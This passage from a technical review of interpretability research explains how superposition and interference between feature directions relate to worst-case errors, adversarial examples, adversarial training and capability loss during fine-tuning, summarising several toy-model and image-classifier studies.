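The same applies to virtual weights. If a target's input direction is exactly the sum of its ten sources' directions, a typical interference weight is only 0.05w, where w is the strength of a functional weight. But the 200 largest positive interference weights would add up to about 37w, nearly four times the 10w that the target receives from its ten sources.

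Far fewer than 200 features can cause an error. The eight largest overlaps with one target add up to about 0.56, which exceeds a threshold of 0.5. Training data can't include every such group. A million features form about 2.5 × 10⁴³ groups of eight, and a token with 200 active features contains 5.5 × 10¹³ of them. Covering every group would therefore take at least 4 × 10²⁹ tokens.

However, real inputs may never activate the worst set. Many features can't be active together, such as those for the first and the last word of a document. A person writing a prompt can choose words but can't set activations directly, and every word activates features that the person did not want. Training may also have arranged the features so that the largest positive overlaps are between features that can't occur together. Normalisation would help slightly, because the 200 worst features would make the activation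 vector about 30% longer than usual, and rescaling it to the usual length would reduce the disturbance from 12 to about 9.

These obstacles make the worst case unlikely, but they don't give a bound. A bound is hard to obtain because limiting the choice to 1,000 features still allows a disturbance of 4.4, as the table shows. To ignore interference on all inputs, a researcher would need to know which combinations of features the model can actually reach, and a list of functional weights doesn't include that.

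### Correct on nearly every input, or on every input

*Two Geometries of Computation in Superposition* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many dimensions a network needs to meet different standards of reliability. The network stores m features along random directions, with k features active at a time, and must compute the AND of every pair in a single layer. Each AND gate adds the readings of its two features and outputs 1 if the sum exceeds a threshold such as 1.5.

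One standard requires the average number of wrong outputs to approach zero, and another requires every output to be correct on nearly every input. The first is stricter because errors come in clusters, and it requires twice as many dimensions when the dictionary is very large compared with the number of active features. Suppose the noise on each reading is typically 0.05. If one active feature reads 1.4 instead of 1, every absent feature that reads above 0.1 will produce a false AND with it. Among a million features, that is about 23,000 errors. Readings as high as 1.4 are extremely rare, but each adds so many errors that they can dominate the average.

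In one simulation, all 4,096 random draws produced a completely correct output, although the calculated average number of errors was about 2.8 × 10¹⁹. The dictionary had 1,024⁶⁴ features, far more than any real network could have, but the result shows that the average number of errors can be very different from the typical number.

Neither standard covers inputs chosen to exploit the feature directions, because the calculations above assume that the active features are random with respect to those directions. If an adversary can choose the active features after seeing the directions, interference can grow in proportion to k instead of √k. Li and colleagues prove that the number of dimensions needed for a correct output on every possible input then grows as k² log m, compared with k log m for random inputs. For 200 active features, this is about 200 times as many dimensions, ignoring constant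 factors.

The theorem concerns random directions, features that are either present or absent, and a single layer that computes every possible AND. A trained network needs only some of these ANDs and might arrange its features to protect them. Still, the result limits what a safety check can infer from sampled inputs, because a network can pass on almost every random input and fail on one chosen with knowledge of its weights.

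### Small changes to many features

Adversarial examples are inputs with small changes that make a network give a wrong answer where a person would still give the right one. Researchers have studied them mostly in image classifiers, where the changes can be too small to see. Superposition could explain why such small changes have large effects.

Suppose someone can change the strengths of all the features, with a total change (the square root of the sum of squares) of at most ε. If the feature directions are orthogonal, this can shift the reading of any one feature by at most ε. If they overlap, the most damaging change adjusts every feature in proportion to its overlap with the target feature. This shifts the target's reading by ε times the square root of the sum of its squared overlaps, including its overlap with itself. When the features cover the dimensions evenly, this sum is n/d, the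 number of features per dimension.

For a million features in 4,096 dimensions, the square root of the number of features per dimension is 15.6. Absent features can only become stronger, so only about half of them can raise the reading, which lowers the factor to 11. A change with a Euclidean norm of 0.1 could therefore shift the reading by 1.1, about as much as if the absent target were fully present. Each of the half a million features would change by about 0.00014 and contribute about two millionths to the reading.

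This calculation applies most directly when someone controls the features themselves, as with the inputs of a toy network. Inside a larger network, a feature becomes active only if its own input passes a threshold, which would remove most changes of 0.00014. Text also can't change by arbitrarily small amounts, because replacing even one word is a large change. The experiments below all used images or artificial data, so they are only indirect evidence about language models.

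Elhage and colleagues connected superposition to adversarial examples in 2022. In their toy networks, vulnerability to adversarial examples more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely followed the number of features per dimension, as the calculation would suggest. They hesitated to say how much superposition contributes to adversarial examples in practice, because there are compelling explanations that don't involve it.

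### Experiments that vary superposition

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, by Gorton and Lewis (2025), extends this experiment. They trained 30 toy networks with 100 features in 20 dimensions, with features present in anywhere from 10% to 100% of inputs, depending on the network. They then attacked the networks by changing each input by at most 10% of the average input size. Networks with rarer features had more superposition and were more vulnerable to these attacks.

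The one exception was that vulnerability dropped sharply when the features were stored in pairs of opposites. Gorton and Lewis do not explain the drop. It may happen because opposites have no positive overlaps, so strengthening an absent feature can lower its partner's reading but can't make an absent partner appear to be present.

In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) tested whether the pattern of overlaps predicts the attacks. Their toy network compressed its input into fewer dimensions than there were classes, then had to choose the class with the most evidence in that input. Because the network is linear up to its final choice, they could calculate the most damaging small change to the input from the class directions. The changes that a standard attack algorithm found had a cosine similarity of 0.97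 with the calculated ones for 6 classes in 2 dimensions, and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions. Random changes had a similarity of zero.

When the network had as many dimensions as classes, it learned orthogonal directions, and none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded. In another test, the researchers forced one class direction to stay orthogonal to all the others during training. Attacks between the remaining classes left that class's inputs unchanged. This suggests that a network could protect a few critical features by giving each its own dimension.

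The researchers also trained vision transformers to classify images, with a narrow layer inserted just before the final classification. When an attack made a model mistake a truck for a car, it also raised the score for ships and lowered the score for horses. The overlaps between the class directions predicted these side effects. For ten classes, the correlation between predicted and actual side effects was 0.89 when the narrow layer had 2 dimensions and 0.16 when it had 10. For a hundred classes, it was 0.61 with 20 dimensions and 0.34 with 100.

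On the ten-class task, the narrowest layer also reduced accuracy on ordinary images from 89% to 59%. However, the pattern doesn't depend on a narrow layer. Increasing weight decay in a model without one made the activations use fewer dimensions and raised the correlation from 0.14 to 0.79.

These attacks use connections that are irrelevant to the correct decision. An explanation that kept only functional weights would omit the connection from evidence for ships to the score for cars, and would make the model seem more robust than it is. Stevinson and colleagues emphasise that superposition is sufficient but not necessary for such vulnerability, so a network without interference could still have other weaknesses.

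Their results also support the earlier concern that comparing networks trained from different seeds can miss interference. In the toy networks, only 5% of attacks designed for one network succeeded on another when the input features were independent. When the data made neighbouring classes occur together, networks with different seeds learned nearly the same arrangement, and 98% of attacks transferred. The vision transformers also learned similar overlaps from different seeds, with correlations between 0.80 and 0.99.

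### Whether robust training reduces superposition

If superposition causes adversarial examples, training a network to resist them might reduce superposition. In Gorton and Lewis's toy networks, adversarial training, which includes altered inputs in the training data, reduced both vulnerability and the number of features per dimension. Networks with ordinary training had about twice as much average interference between features. Many of the robust networks were also less vulnerable than expected from their remaining superposition, which suggests that the arrangement of the overlaps matters as well as their total.

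Gorton and Lewis offer the intuition, without a derivation, that ordinary training minimises average interference, whereas adversarial training minimises the worst case. This would explain why a weight that is harmless on average can make a model vulnerable to attack.

Gorton and Lewis also studied a larger model, the image classifier ResNet18, using published versions trained to resist attacks of different strengths. Sparse autoencoders reconstructed the activations of the more robust versions more accurately, which they interpret as a sign of less superposition. They could not change superposition directly in a real model, so they could not test whether it causes the vulnerability there. In the last stage of the network, an ordinary image activated 126 features on average, and an image altered by the stronger of two attacks activated 351. We would expect this increase if attacks work by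 activating many interfering features, but the autoencoder might also need more features because altered images are unusual.

In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) proposes that adversarial training makes a network drop features that small changes can easily disrupt, leaving it fewer features to store. Using the same toy design, Elimadi made 30 features strong, with values up to 6, and 70 weak, with values up to 0.2. The adversarially trained network dropped exactly the 70 weak features at all four sparsity levels. The network with ordinary training kept all 100 features at the two highest sparsity levels.

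The exact match is less surprising given the size of the attack, which could change an input by up to 10% of the average input size, or about 1 in this dataset. That is five times the greatest possible strength of a weak feature, so an attack could easily erase any weak feature or make it appear when it was absent. The experiment shows that a network will drop features it can't protect from attack, but it doesn't show how real features divide into strong and weak ones. Elimadi describes the explanation as conceptual and has not tested it on real models.

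In larger experiments, adversarial training didn't always reduce superposition. In *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) estimate how many features a layer effectively uses. They train a sparse autoencoder, calculate each feature's share p of the total activation, and take the exponential of the entropy, −Σ p ln p. Four features with equal shares count as 4, while four with shares of 97%, 1%, 1% and 1% count as about 1.2. They divide this count by the number of neurons to measure superposition. In toy networks, the measure correlated at 0.94 with reference values calculated directly from the weights.

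They then applied adversarial training to several kinds of image classifier:

- On tasks with two classes, the number of effective features rose, by up to a factor of two.
- On tasks with ten classes, it often fell, by up to 60%.
- Narrow networks tended to lose features, and wide networks tended to gain them.
- In ResNet-18, the early layers lost up to half of their features, while the deep layers had up to four times as many.

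Bereska and colleagues conclude that a network with spare capacity can add features that make it more robust, while a network without it has to drop some. This may explain why their results differ from those of Gorton and Lewis, whose ResNet18 had the much harder task of distinguishing the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. Several patterns remain unexplained, including why moderate adversarial training sometimes increased the number of features while stronger training reduced it. The estimates also depend on the autoencoder's settings, so they are best suited to comparing networks, and the experiments do not establish causation.

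A model can become more robust while its number of features per neuron rises, perhaps because the new features are arranged so that they rarely do harm. So a safety check can't use the total amount of superposition as a measure of risk. A more useful check would find which features can disturb a particular feature, and by how much, on inputs the model could receive.

### Features that merge during fine-tuning

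Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a smaller dataset, usually to prepare it for a particular task. It often damages abilities the model already had. Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Unifying and Beyond the Theory of Pervasive Capability Degradation in LLM Post-training*, attribute this damage to interference.

Their explanation is that most features rarely occur together in the varied data the model was originally trained on, so it can store them in nearly orthogonal directions and tolerate the small overlaps. A narrow dataset covers far fewer subjects, and some of its features may be active together almost all the time. The total interference between N such features grows as N². The model can make these features orthogonal if it has room. Otherwise, it can reduce the interference by merging them into a single direction, which barely hurts its performance on the narrow dataset.

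The merged direction causes errors when one of the features later occurs alone. Suppose fine-tuning has merged features a and b, which were orthogonal. An input with only feature a, at strength 1, then gives a reading of 0.5 for both a and b. If N features have merged, each reads 1/N, so with ten features the correct reading falls from 1 to 0.1 and the nine absent features read 0.1 each. Chen and colleagues emphasise the false readings, but in this case the loss of the correct reading is the larger error.

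The error then passes through the later layers and shifts the logits towards tokens associated with the merged features. The model's prediction changes only if the shift exceeds the gap between the logits of the correct token and a competing one. A general ability can therefore appear intact on questions where this gap was large and fail on those where it was small.

Much of this account depends on Chen and colleagues' assumptions that features are fixed directions that combine linearly, and that each layer has an equivalent larger set of weights with one row for each feature. Fine-tuning, however, changes the real weights, where adjusting one connection affects many others. Chen and colleagues also use feature reconstruction error as a stand-in for a language model's loss, and they estimate how errors travel through later layers with a first-order approximation, which may fail if the errors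 are large. Features in ordinary models may also overlap more than the theory assumes, since the experiments on word statistics found that related words share directions even before fine-tuning.

They measured task performance. Their training loss limits changes in the gaps between the correct token's logit and those of its competitors. They report that it outperformed existing methods on 14 fine-tuning tasks with three families of language models, both on the new task and on general abilities, and took about 1.3 times the computation of ordinary fine-tuning. These results support the method more than the explanation, because preventing large changes to the model's outputs should preserve its general abilities whatever would otherwise have damaged them. A better test of the explanation would follow individual feature directions through fine-tuning and check whether the abilities that decline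 are the ones that depend on the features that merge.

Adding general text to the fine-tuning data protects a feature only if the feature occurs in that text, and this part of the argument depends less on these assumptions. If a feature occurs on average once every N tokens, the text needs about 3N tokens for a 95% chance of including it at least once. A typical feature in Ameisen and colleagues' largest transcoder for their 18-layer model is active on about one token in 114,000, so it would need about 340,000 tokens. A feature that occurs once in a billion tokens would need 3 billion. Chen and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning datasets are far too small to cover the rarest features, so nothing in the data prevents those features' connections from changing.

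A list of functional weights therefore applies only to the model it came from. Fine-tuning can change both the features and how often they occur together, and in the pentagon example a change in frequency alone turned a slightly helpful weight into a harmful one. A researcher who had approved a model after inspecting its functional weights would have to repeat the analysis after fine-tuning. The new dictionary and test data would also have to include the rare features missing from the fine-tuning data, since ordinary text would seldom reveal changes to their connections.
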